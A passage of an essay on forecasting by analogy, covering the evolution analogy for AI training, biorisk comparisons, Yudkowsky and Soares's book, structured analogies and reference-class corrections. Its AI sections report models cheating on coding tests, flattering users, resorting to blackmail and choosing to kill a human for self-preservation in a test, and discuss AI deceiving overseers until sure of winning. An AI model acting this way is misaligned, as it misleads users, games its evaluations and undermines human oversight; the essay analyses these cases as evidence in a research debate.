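The first three questions are based on Hesse's and Bartha's requirements, and the last follows from Norton's view that an analogy is a factual claim. The last question matters most when people know little about the target. Eighteenth-century physicists compared heat with a fluid because it flows from hotter places to colder ones. Fluid is neither created nor destroyed as it flows, so they concluded that heat isn't either. They had no obvious reason to think that the cause was absent or blocked. But if they were right, work could not produce heat, and in the nineteenth century James Joule and others showed that it can.

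### Evolution as a model of AI training

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) makes two predictions by comparing AI training with evolution. He expects an AI's abilities to extend far beyond its training at some point, so that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering without having practised its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection against bad rocket engineers. He also expects the AI's good conduct to prove shallow at that point. Here the comparison is with apes, which ate because they were hungry and not in order to leave more descendants, even though selection favoured apes that left more.

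The prediction about conduct depends on this mapping:

| Evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve its score |
| Passing on more genes | Scoring well in training |
| Hunger, sexual desire and other drives | Whatever motives the system acquires |
| A world with cheap sugar and contraception | Situations the system meets after release |

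In the human case, selection kept whatever drives went along with having more descendants at the time. A taste for sugar led people to ripe fruit, and sexual desire led to children. Nobody could have aimed at spreading their genes, because nobody knew genes existed. People then changed their surroundings much faster than selection could adjust their drives, and the drives no longer had the same results.

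Much of this cause is present in AI. Training scores a system on what it does, and the system could do the right thing for many different reasons. Its surroundings also change when people give it new tools and new jobs. But the cause is weaker in AI in two ways. First, developers can retrain a system much faster than selection can change a species. Second, a system trained on human writing has some concept of honesty before anyone rewards it for being honest, which selection lacked, so training could use that concept to give the system the intended aim directly.

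A further objection, from Quintin Pope, is that humans aren't the example Soares needs of a system that was trained in one environment and then behaved differently in another. Modern humans didn't grow up on the savannah before moving to cities. Each person's brain learns, starting at birth, from the rewards and surprises of that person's own life. On this view, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different experiences, so it isn't surprising that they behave differently.

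Pope also disputes the predicted leap in abilities. People who expect it argue that evolution built brains, which then improved far faster than evolution could improve them, and that gradient descent will likewise build something that outpaces it. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope answers that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. One plausible cause is that genes carry none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Most knowledge died with each generation until people could pass it on through language and teaching, and then it accumulated quickly. A network keeps what it has learned from one gradient descent update to the next, so its training has no similar barrier to remove.

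Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that evolution had much less control over its result than gradient descent has. Selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They think learning in a human brain is a better comparison, because it also works directly on the connections that determine behaviour. They write that "you do get what you train for". For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree.

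Soares's side has a good answer to Pope. Evolution shaped the genome, and with it the drives and ways of learning that a baby starts with, even though it didn't train anyone's adult brain. Those drives evolved in one environment and now operate in another. For example, a modern child has to learn that ice cream exists but likes sugar from the start.

Gradient descent gives developers only limited control, because it can adjust every connection but only in the direction that improves the score. If two motives would lead to identical behaviour throughout training, both would get the same score, so the score wouldn't favour the one the developers intended. The difference would appear only in a situation where the motives conflict, and more precise adjustments wouldn't remove this problem. One motive may still be easier for a network to learn, but we can't infer from human evolution whether it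 would be the intended one.

The comparison with learning within a lifetime should be tested the same way. Children absorb the morals around them partly because they are born with a desire for approval and a tendency to copy others. An AI trained on human writing does copy people in a sense, but it's unclear whether it acquires anything like a desire for approval. The lending example is also about what people believe, while the worry about AI is about what it will do. Many medieval merchants knew that their church condemned usury, but they still charged interest and disguised it as profit from exchanging currency. Barnett and his co-authors are right that gradient descent works more like a brain than like natural selection, but this is less reassuring than they suggest.

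If the comparison with evolution holds, AI systems should already be doing things that scored well in training but that nobody wanted. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this when it regularly cheated on coding tasks, as did OpenAI's ChatGPT when it became extremely flattering after an update. A program can pass a test without solving the problem, and flattery can please a user without helping, just as sugar can satisfy hunger without providing much nourishment.

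But Barnett and his co-authors could cite the same examples in their favor. A system that cheats because cheating earned a high score has learned what its training rewarded. The table above has no row for what the developers intended, because evolution had no intentions. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, lists a 2023 post by Kaj Sotala with a similar point in its title, "Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target". Soares would have better evidence if a system in new surroundings pursued an aim that its training never rewarded. The predicted leap in abilities is much harder to check, because it is hard to name anything we should see before it happens.

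Humans prove that a process which selects only for results can produce a capable agent with different aims, so anyone who thinks this could never happen in AI training has to explain why humans are an exception. But, like Miller's catalogue of disasters, this single example can't be used to estimate how often this happens. It also doesn't show how far an AI's aims would diverge or whether developers would notice in time. Even the human case is ambiguous, because people use contraception, but there are more than eight billion of them, which is a great success so far if judged only by number of descendants.

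### Biological risk as a model of AI risk

Forecasters and policymakers also compare AI with dangerous pathogens. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim argues that the differences outweigh the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences, whereas AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, politics or the economy. Countries have long experience of fighting epidemics, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Manheim guessed that at most a few thousand people were then working on managing the risks of AI. Doctors and laboratories had rules for reporting diseases and handling dangerous germs, but he found no comparable standards for AI and no organisation to receive accident reports.

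Some readers challenged the facts. One pointed out that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems. Another doubted that anyone understands immunity well, because immunologists asked whether a new vaccine will trigger an autoimmune reaction will usually say to run the tests. Manheim replied that biologists at least have reliable, if expensive, tests, while nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

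A commenter raised a more basic objection. He thought, as Hanson did about the hammer and the mask, that likeness depends on the purpose of the comparison, so it made no sense to ask whether the differences outweigh the similarities overall. Manheim agreed that careful people would compare AI and pathogens on specific points, but said that in his experience many people don't. He had no objection to someone saying that AI is advancing exponentially and that COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early, but he strongly opposed general claims, such as that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens.

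The commenter is right about the logic, as one of Manheim's own observations shows. He notes that biologists tend to follow safety rules because the rules protect their own health. Suppose a policymaker predicts that AI researchers will follow voluntary safety rules because biologists do. AI researchers don't risk infection by skipping a safety check, so they lack an important reason that biologists have to comply. We should expect them to comply less, unless legal liability or something else gives them a similar reason. The variety of ways in which AI could do harm doesn't affect this prediction, but it would matter a great deal to a prediction that society's defences will work as well against AI as against disease.

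Even the claim Manheim accepts needs a qualification. Delay is harmful in an epidemic because each infected person infects others, whether or not anyone wants the disease to spread. AI has also advanced quickly, but only because companies keep paying for chips and training. A government could therefore slow AI by restricting what companies do, which it can't do with a virus. Early action may still be wise, but we can't tell from the epidemic alone how much harm waiting would do.

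### The parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The comparison with evolution is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would have preferences very different from ours, and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They also argue that nobody can predict what an AI will want once it has more power, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream.

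Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, object that the book uses parables in place of evidence. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and one of the book's three parts is entirely about a fictional AI named Sable. The main chapter on why AI would have the wrong motives includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI, Mink. They say the chapter contains almost no empirical research. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof, but they think a theory about current training methods should make predictions about current systems.

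Yudkowsky and Soares cite current systems in an online appendix. Their examples include cheating, flattery, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, and several models choosing to kill a human to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed. Barnett and his co-authors answer that these failings are rare and recognizably human, so they are evidence of human-like drives rather than alien ones. But a human-like AI might not be safe either. One commenter on their essay observed that a human who became superintelligent could be disastrous for ordinary selfish reasons. Rare failings would also matter more in a system so powerful that people couldn't recover from one.

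The two sides also disagree about what a chatbot's friendly behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it weak evidence, because developers train chatbots until they say friendly things. Barnett and his co-authors compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. They argue that many motives could explain the cookies, but that it is silly to believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

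But the comparison with the colleague fails the test. We trust a colleague who brings in cookies because we know a great deal about people who bring food to work, and almost none of them poison it. We have no similar record for superintelligent AI. Nor has anyone trained the colleague to look generous, as developers train AI to behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably give more weight to bad behaviour that developers tried to prevent than to good behaviour that they trained for. But the bad behaviour mainly shows that developers have imperfect control, which is far from showing that an AI would kill everyone.

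Other commenters defended arguments that don't rest on experiments. If a dangerous behaviour requires abilities that today's systems lack, nobody can observe it yet, so a sound argument may be the only warning. One commenter complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a test, critics dismiss the test as artificial. Their defence is a fair answer to anyone who rejects all theoretical arguments, but each step of such an argument needs to be strong enough to stand without observations.

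The book's central argument doesn't need the parables. It is that training rewards behaviour, that many different motives could produce the rewarded behaviour, and that most of those motives would have terrible results in a superintelligent system, so training will almost certainly produce a terrible one. The step from "most" to "almost certainly" is weak because it works only if training is about equally likely to produce each possible motive, and there is no reason to assume that. In the cookie example, most conceivable motives for bringing the cookies aren't kind, yet kindness is the usual one. The ice cream example doesn't justify the step either, since it shows only that a surprising preference can arise. But Barnett and his co-authors haven't shown that training favours the intended motive strongly enough to be safe. Researchers can investigate which motives training tends to produce,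 and the answer would do more to settle the dispute than a better parable.

The last disagreement is about whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they will have only one try, because a system strong enough to kill everyone must never attempt it. They answer the suggestion that AI might improve slowly with another parable, in which people try to enslave dragons and the dragons roast them once fully grown, however long that takes. Barnett and his co-authors object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. They expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which, like a company such as Microsoft, it has some power to resist control but can't take over the world. They also point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because OpenAI released them, noticed problems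 and fixed them.

This is also an argument by analogy, with early language models as the source case and superintelligence as the target. The early models improved because developers could see each fault and survive it. This will keep working as long as faults stay visible and small, and slow progress would give developers more chances to find them. Defenders of the book accept that people are getting better at controlling weak systems, but doubt that the lessons will carry over to the first system that could win a conflict with humanity. Such a system might behave well until it was sure of winning, in which case developers would never see the most important faults in testing. Anyone who relies on the record of past models should therefore look for signs that AI systems behave differently when they appear to know they are being tested.

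## Turning past cases into a probability, and how accurate the results are

Even a source case that passes every test of likeness doesn't give a forecaster a probability. Suppose a forecaster decides that electric motors, the telephone and the personal computer are all fair guides to how fast businesses will adopt AI. They now have three cases with different outcomes, and probably a hunch. Two procedures can turn these into an estimate. *Structured analogies* collects past cases from experts and applies a fixed rule to them. A correction devised by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky moves a hunch towards the average of a reference class.

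### Structured analogies

The US Environmental Protection Agency once approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, by analogy with Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Its officials thought Milford Haven was the most comparable site and considered no others. Two analysts objected in 1986 that the port hadn't operated long enough to prove it was safe. Ten years later the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong describe this case in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004). They suspect that people who forecast by analogy usually stop searching once they find one case that supports their forecast.

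Their procedure divides the work between experts, who supply the cases, and an administrator, who derives the forecast:

1. The administrator writes a short and accurate description of the target, preferably with a list of possible outcomes. Advice should come from unbiased people, or from people with opposite biases.
2. The administrator recruits at least five experts who are likely to know of similar situations.
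3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. Each expert lists the similarities and differences, rates every analogy from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the outcomes on the list.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the outcome of the analogy that the expert rated most similar.

In one of the conflicts Green and Armstrong used, a telecommunications company had made a hostile bid for another firm after turning down an offer of its mobile business alone. One expert filled in the form like this:

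| Analogy | Similarity (0 to 10) | Outcome it implies |
|---|---|---|
| A bank takeover | 8 | The bid succeeds at about the price offered |
| A merger of government agencies | 4 | The bid succeeds at a much higher price |
| A merger of two facilities | 3 | The bidder buys only the mobile business |

The rule selects the bank takeover and ignores the other two cases, so the forecast is that the bid will succeed at about the price offered.

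This predicts one outcome but doesn't yet give a probability. With several experts, the administrator could report the share of forecasts for each outcome as its probability, such as 60 percent if three of five experts predict it. But Green and Armstrong scored their forecasts only as right or wrong, so their results don't show whether outcomes predicted by three in five experts happen 60 percent of the time.

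### Correcting an intuitive forecast

An editor reads the manuscript of a novel and thinks that only one recent book in twenty was more impressive. If someone asks how well it will sell, the editor will probably place it in the top 5 percent for sales too. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, use this example to explain a common mistake, which is to make a prediction as extreme as the impression behind it. That would be correct only if the editor's impressions predicted sales perfectly. In reality, books that impress editors often sell badly, so the best prediction lies somewhere between the editor's figure and the average for such books:

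corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between intuitive estimates of this kind and actual outcomes. If r is 0, the editor's impressions are useless and the best estimate for every book is the class average. If r is 1, the intuitive estimate needs no correction.

To use the formula, a forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the average outcome in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, and estimates r. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, books of the relevant type sell 4,000 copies on average and the expert expects this one to sell 12,000. The expert also believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives 0.6, which Kahneman and Tversky accept as a crude approximation to r. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000),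 or 8,800 copies.

The same calculation works for the spread of a technology. In this invented example, comparable technologies took an average of 25 years to reach most businesses. A forecaster who has seen an impressive new AI product expects it to take 8 years. If r is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 25 + 0.3 × (8 − 25) = 19.9, or about 20 years. The answer depends heavily on r:

| Pairs the forecaster would put in the right order | r | Corrected estimate |
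|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 0 | 25 years |
| 65% | 0.3 | 19.9 years |
| 75% | 0.5 | 16.5 years |
| 90% | 0.8 | 11.4 years |
| 100% | 1 | 8 years |

Each 0.1 increase in r lowers the estimate by 1.7 years. Two forecasters with the same reference class and the same hunch could therefore disagree by more than eight years if one sets r at 0.3 and the other at 0.8.

The best way to estimate r is to compare past forecasts with what happened. When an expert has no such record, Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing the task with others whose predictability is known. For example, an editor might feel able to predict sales better than sports commentators predict the margin of a football game, but less well than weather forecasters predict the temperature two days ahead. Kahneman and Tversky warn that these estimates tend to be too high, because people remember their striking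 successes and believe in hindsight that events were easier to foresee than they were.

Hardly anyone has a long record of forecasting how advanced AI will affect society, which is a reason to choose a low r. A low r gives nearly all the weight to the reference class average, so it is a modest choice only if that average deserves trust. People who disagree about what AI resembles will choose different classes, and the formula doesn't account for uncertainty about which class to use.

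#### From an estimate to a probability

To answer a question such as "Will most businesses use this within ten years?", the forecaster needs a range of years rather than a single number. Kahneman and Tversky also give a rule for finding this range. The range for the individual case is the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between estimates and outcomes. The rule holds if the outcomes roughly follow a bell curve and have a linear relationship with the estimates.

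Suppose that 90 percent of the technologies in the invented class took between 5 and 45 years, a 40-year range. With r at 0.3, the multiplier is about 0.95, so the range for the new product is about 38 years, from 1 to 39. The forecaster's hunch moves the estimate by five years but barely reduces the uncertainty. This surprised many of Kahneman and Tversky's students. Even an r of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8 percent.

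The bell curve then gives about an 11 percent chance that a technology in the class will reach most businesses within ten years, and about a 20 percent chance for the new product. The hunch nearly doubles the estimate, which is reasonable for weak evidence, but someone who trusted the hunch of 8 years alone would have put the chance well above half. However, the calculation also gives the product about a 4 percent chance of reaching most businesses in a negative number of years, because a bell curve this wide extends below zero. When the lower end of the range matters, the forecaster should count cases in the class or use a curve that starts at zero.

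People who set such ranges by intuition usually make them much too narrow. In studies cited by Kahneman and Tversky, people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer. The answer should have fallen outside about 2 percent of those ranges, but it typically fell outside more than 25 percent. Telling people to widen their ranges helped little, which is why Kahneman and Tversky prefer to calculate a range from the reference class.

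An expert could object that this method will almost never predict anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky agree, but reply that a forecaster with imperfect judgement can predict a few exceptional outcomes correctly only by wrongly predicting many others. They think these false alarms do too much harm in most situations. This is a good answer for a publisher, who loses money on every book wrongly predicted to be a best-seller. It is a weaker answer when the exceptional outcome is a catastrophe, since one miss could do more harm than any number of false alarms. In that case the forecaster should pay more attention to the ends of the range than to the corrected estimate, and Kahneman and Tversky note that the range may matter more for a decision.

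They also say that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure when they proposed it. The mathematical argument for moving an estimate towards the average is very strong, but whether people benefit in practice depends on how well they can choose the class and estimate r.

### An experiment on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested their own procedure on eight real conflicts. They disguised each conflict, described it in no more than two pages, and gave three to six possible outcomes. They then emailed experts, mostly through mailing lists likely to reach specialists in conflict or forecasting. Some experts received the structured questionnaire, and others only had to choose the outcome they expected. Green and Armstrong discarded eight responses from experts who recognized the conflict.

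The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts:

| Conflict | Guessing at random | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile telecommunications bid | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes demanding 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's grievance over a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
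| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries' quarrel over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| **Average** | **28** | **32** | **46** |

The journal version, Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), reports the same two averages. Unaided experts did little better than random guessing, and structured analogies did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. If the method made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would appear by chance about one time in 25. The largest gain was in the dam dispute, and without that conflict the averages would be about 39 percent for structured analogies and 29 percent for unaided experts.

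The experiment's one serious weakness is that Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the two methods at random. They thought random assignment was unnecessary because they wanted experts rather than a representative sample. But the structured questionnaire took more work and fewer people returned it, so those who did may have been more careful or better informed than the rest.

Other results cast some doubt on this explanation for the gain. Some experts accepted the structured questionnaire but couldn't think of any analogy. Green and Armstrong counted their forecasts as unaided. These forecasts were right 34 percent of the time, about the same as those of other unaided experts, so willingness to do extra work didn't help on its own. General expertise doesn't seem to explain the gain either. Among experts who used analogies, those with at least five years as conflict specialists did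 slightly worse than those with less.

Forecasts were more accurate when experts knew more about particular cases. Experts with one analogy were right 38 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those with two or more. Forecasts based on an analogy from the expert's own life, or that of someone close, were right 49 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for cases known only from other people's accounts. When an expert had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one, accuracy was 60 percent. The 60 percent figure comes from only 23 forecasts, about three for each conflict.

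The fixed rule also helped. After filling in the form, the experts made their own predictions, which were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rule. In 22 cases, the expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies. Those predictions were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the rule applied to the same analogies. Differences between participants can't explain this gap, because both forecasts came from the same people. The sample of 22 cases is small, but the result fits the rule's purpose of stopping people from collecting evidence and then ignoring it.

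Discussion with colleagues didn't help. Experts who collaborated were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those who worked alone, and they took a median of 45 minutes rather than 30.

Experts with several analogies may have done better because they had a better chance of finding one close match, or because they understood this kind of conflict better. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It seems less likely that the errors in their cases cancelled out. Green and Armstrong tried four other rules that used all of an expert's analogies, such as choosing the outcome that most of them implied, and these were right only 39 or 40 percent of the time.

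### Tests on investments, films and electronic goods

Business forecasters can often look up hundreds of earlier cases, which gives them an advantage over anyone predicting a war or a strike. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests in business settings. In one, a study of private-equity investments (stakes in companies that don't trade on a stock exchange), a reference class gave better results than a few analogies the decision maker already knew.

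This is compatible with Green and Armstrong's finding that direct experience helps, because the two studies compared different things. Green and Armstrong compared cases that experts had lived through with cases they had read about, while Lovallo and colleagues compared a few familiar cases with a whole class. Someone who knows a case well can better judge how it resembles the target, but the cases one person knows are still a poor sample. For example, an investor may remember the deals that made a fortune and forget the many that returned a little.

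In their other test, Lovallo and colleagues predicted film revenues using similarity-based forecasting, which combines a reference class with judgements of how similar each past case is to the new one. In an invented example, five earlier films earned $20, $30, $40, $50 and $160 million, and a forecaster rates their similarity to the new film as 8, 6, 4, 1 and 1. The simple average is $60 million. For the weighted average, the forecaster multiplies each film's revenue by its rating, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the ratings, which gives $35.5 million. The $160 million film gets only a twentieth of the total weight. They found that their method predicted revenue better than regression models, which estimate from past data how much each feature of a film adds to its earnings.

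#### Similarity helped less with new electronic products

Companies often have to forecast a product's sales before any have been made. One common approach is to assume that the product will spread as an earlier one did. In the 1990s, for example, managers forecasting satellite television judged that subscriptions would grow as they had for cable television in the 1980s, rather than follow the pattern of colour television in the 1960s. The results looked promising, but there were only five figures to check them against.

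Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested this approach on a much larger scale. They used 23 products launched in the United States before 1995, such as camcorders, fax machines and cordless telephones, to forecast sales of 21 later ones, such as DVD players, digital cameras and smartphones. They checked the forecasts against 210 yearly sales figures.

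They described each product's history with the *Bass model*, which assumes that some people buy a product on their own initiative and others because people around them have it:

new buyers this year = (p + q × share of the market that has already bought) × number who haven't bought yet

The number p measures buying on one's own initiative, and q measures imitation. In a market of one million households with p at 0.02 and q at 0.4, 20,000 households buy in the first year. In the second year, 2 percent of the market already owns the product, so the number of new buyers is (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02) × 980,000, or about 27,000. Sales grow as more owners influence others, then fall as fewer households are left to buy. A forecaster who borrows p and q from an earlier product gets the shape of its sales curve, but has to estimate the size of the market from another source, such as a survey.

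Goodwin and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the earlier products. They measured similarity by thirteen features, including whether the product was portable, whether its main use was entertainment, and how many days an average earner would have to work to afford it. The errors below are the average miss as a percentage of the new product's average yearly sales:

| Source of p and q | Average error |
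|---|---|
| The best single product, picked with hindsight | 30% |
| The five most similar products | 53% |
| All 23 products | 53% |
| A regression on the products' features | 54% |
| The three most similar products | 59% |
| The single most similar product | 65% |
| One product chosen at random | 69% |
| Averages published in two earlier studies | 69% and 103% |

Forecasts based on the single most similar product were not significantly better than forecasts based on one picked at random. Using more products helped, but almost all of the improvement came from the first five or six. In the extreme case of DVD players, the forecast error was 113 percent using the most similar earlier product and 16 percent using the average of the five most similar.

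The top row suggests why similarity helped so little. One of the 23 products usually had a history that would have given a fairly good forecast, but comparing products on the thirteen features didn't reveal which one. Some of those features probably have little to do with how fast people buy things. In the regression, price, use for entertainment and how soon people replace the product were related to p or q, but a similarity score that also counts irrelevant features will often be highest for the wrong product.

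Even the better methods missed by about half of a product's average sales. A company forecasting at launch would have done worse, because Goodwin and colleagues estimated the eventual size of each market from later sales, which it couldn't have known. They point out that this helped all the methods equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Averaging over several cases improved their sales forecasts but did not improve the forecasts of conflicts in Green and Armstrong's study. One likely reason is that errors in sales forecasts can cancel out. If one source product spread faster than the product being forecast and another spread more slowly, their average may be about right, but a forecaster can't average "the nurses strike" and "the nurses settle". Green and Armstrong also told experts to list every analogy they could think of, however remote, and several poor matches can outweigh one good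 one. A forecaster who needs a quantity should therefore average at least five cases. For a choice between distinct outcomes, it is less clear that extra cases should count toward the forecast, though they still give the forecaster more analogies to choose from.

Averaging couldn't correct an error that all the source products shared. The later products had higher values of q, meaning imitation drove their sales more strongly. The regression underestimated q by 0.26 on average, a large error for a number that usually lies between 0 and 1. q may have risen because the internet spread recommendations faster or because prices fell more quickly. Nobody could have learned of the increase from products launched before 1995, even with fifty more of them.

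### When the pattern stops

An analogy can also remain popular for decades while giving bad forecasts. In *Forecasting the future of technology by analogy*, Schnaars (2009) examined two of the twentieth century's longest-running cases of predicting demand for a new technology from the spread of an earlier one. He concluded that both analogies misled forecasters more than they helped. Two prominent cases can't establish how often such analogies fail, because accurate ones may attract less attention. But they are good evidence that long use doesn't make an analogy reliable, and that applies to the common comparison of AI to electricity.

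AI systems now make forecasts too, and they seem to be vulnerable to a related error. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes failures by forecasting agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. (LLMs are large language models, and an agent here is a system that researches a question before giving a probability.) In three examples, the agent noticed a pattern in past events and trusted it too much:

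| Question about late 2025 | Pattern the agent relied on | Its probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the EU amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again between 15 October and 31 December? | Amendments in February, April, July and September | 95% | No amendment until March 2026 |
| Will the Argentine peso lose at least 8 percent of its official value by 31 December? | A fall of 6.5 percent in five days | 85% | A fall of about 5 percent |
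| Will New York's election for mayor draw at least 1.3 million ballots? | No such turnout since 2001 | 25% | 2.2 million ballots |

In the sanctions case, the agent had found the reason the pattern would end. The EU had been working towards a legal deadline in October, and the large September package met it. The agent noted that this might reduce the need for further action, but dismissed a pause because that would contradict "established patterns". It made a similar mistake with the peso. Its notes mentioned an election six days away that the governing side was expected to win, and a win would normally strengthen the currency. The peso rose by roughly 10 percent the day after the vote.

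These errors are nearly the opposite of the one that worried Kahneman and Tversky, who thought people give past cases too little weight. But the agent's three patterns, drawn from four amendments, five days of trading and about five elections, were not proper reference classes. Kahneman and Tversky also observed that people are more confident in a small, consistent set of data than in a larger, less consistent one, and the agent's errors look much like that. If the amendments had arrived at random, at the same rate of four in nine and a half months, the chance of at least one more in the remaining two and a half months would have been about 65 percent. To reach 95 percent, the agent needed the amendments' even spacing, which came from a deadline that had passed.

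The evidence for a general tendency is weak. FutureSearch's author found the examples by looking through failed forecasts, and any forecaster who gives many 95 percent forecasts will get some wrong. A fair test would compare the agent's probabilities with the outcomes on every question where it relied on a historical pattern, including those where the pattern held. The author reports seeing this error more often than the reverse, but gives no count. The agents were also built mainly on one model, and later models may behave differently. For now, the finding is a good reason to ask an AI forecaster what caused the pattern it cites, but not to lower its probabilities by a fixed amount.

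### Which questions about AI these results cover

The tests above mostly concern questions that have many precedents and get an answer fairly soon, such as how a pay dispute will end or how much a film will earn. Some questions about AI are of this kind, and the tests are a reasonable guide to how accurate forecasts about them would be. A company predicting how quickly customers will buy an AI device could average the sales curves of five or six earlier products, and should expect an error of 50% or more. A government predicting whether two AI companies will settle a lawsuit could first ask experts how similar disputes ended.

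Forecasters can sometimes make a hard question answerable by changing what they measure. Kahneman and Tversky note that the costs of developing two new technologies may be impossible to compare, but the percentage by which each project exceeded its budget is easy to compare, because it depends on how realistic planners are. Similarly, although there is no good reference class for the date on which an AI company will finish an unprecedented system, a forecaster can count how often technology companies have missed dates they announced in advance, and by how much.

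We can't make such a change of units for the question of whether people will keep control of an AI more capable than they are. Kahneman and Tversky accept that many forecasting problems are essentially unique, with little or no useful record of similar cases. Their examples from 1977 were the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, both of which have far more in common with past events than superintelligence does. They also explained that weather forecasters avoid the usual overconfidence because similar conditions recur and the forecasters soon learn whether they were right, whereas someone who forecasts the arrival of superintelligence will get that feedback at most once.

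The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) presents Green and Armstrong's five steps as a way to project how a technology will develop, and cites their research as evidence that the structure improves accuracy. But that research tested predictions of what people would decide in a conflict. The steps quite possibly improve technology forecasts too, since people also stop at the first convenient analogy in other settings. Goodwin and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because using the product judged most similar worked no better than choosing one at random.

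One claim of success involves AI directly. Parthasarathy (2024), in *Using historical cases to shape public and policy discussion about emerging technologies*, describes using the history of older technologies to anticipate the effects of new ones. Her group at the University of Michigan has applied this method to facial recognition in schools, hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines, large language models and small nuclear reactors, and she reports that it accurately predicted many of their effects. This is the group's own assessment. A list of all the predictions, including the failures, would let readers compare the method with an unaided expert or with guessing.

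No experiment has measured how often structured analogies produce correct forecasts on questions like whether AI will escape human control. If a panel of experts used the method to forecast that it will or won't, nobody should therefore attach an accuracy of 46 or 60 percent to their answer. The procedure would still have some value, because the experts would have to list their cases, ratings and outcomes, and a critic could change any of them and see how the answer changes.

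## How error grows when one analogy rests on another

The accuracy tests described so far used one analogy at a time, or several about the same question. Many arguments about AI chain analogies together instead. Someone may compare AI with nuclear weapons to argue that governments will fear it, then compare chips with uranium to argue that governments can control it, and then compare a future AI treaty with a past nuclear one. Critics of such arguments claim that each added analogy makes the forecast worse.

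Each uncertain analogy in a chain lowers the probability that the whole chain holds. If the analogies supply quantities, their errors multiply. If they claim that each case resembles the next, the first and last cases may have nothing in common. Forecasters can't average these errors away, as they could with several analogies for the same question, because each analogy in the chain answers a different question.

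### When every link has to hold

One commenter on the AI risk debate thinks forecasters reason like Sherlock Holmes, who makes a few observations, deduces W, X and Y, and then announces Z as if it were certain. If each deduction has a 70 percent chance of being right, and Z has an 80 percent chance when all three are right, the argument works only 27 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8). This is the probability that W, X, Y and Z are all true. The commenter takes it as the probability of Z, which could be higher because Z may be true even if one of the deductions is wrong.

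A forecast therefore needs one more number, which is the probability of the outcome if the chain breaks:

forecast = P × (probability of the outcome if the chain holds) + (1 − P) × (probability if it breaks)

Suppose a chain has four links, and each has a 0.8 probability of holding once the earlier ones do. The probability P that every link holds is then 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If the outcome has a probability of 0.9 when the chain holds and 0.2 when it breaks, the forecast is 0.41 × 0.9 + 0.59 × 0.2, or about 0.49. Someone who accepted 0.9 because they found each link convincing would be far too confident.

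| Number of links, each at 0.8 | Probability that all hold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

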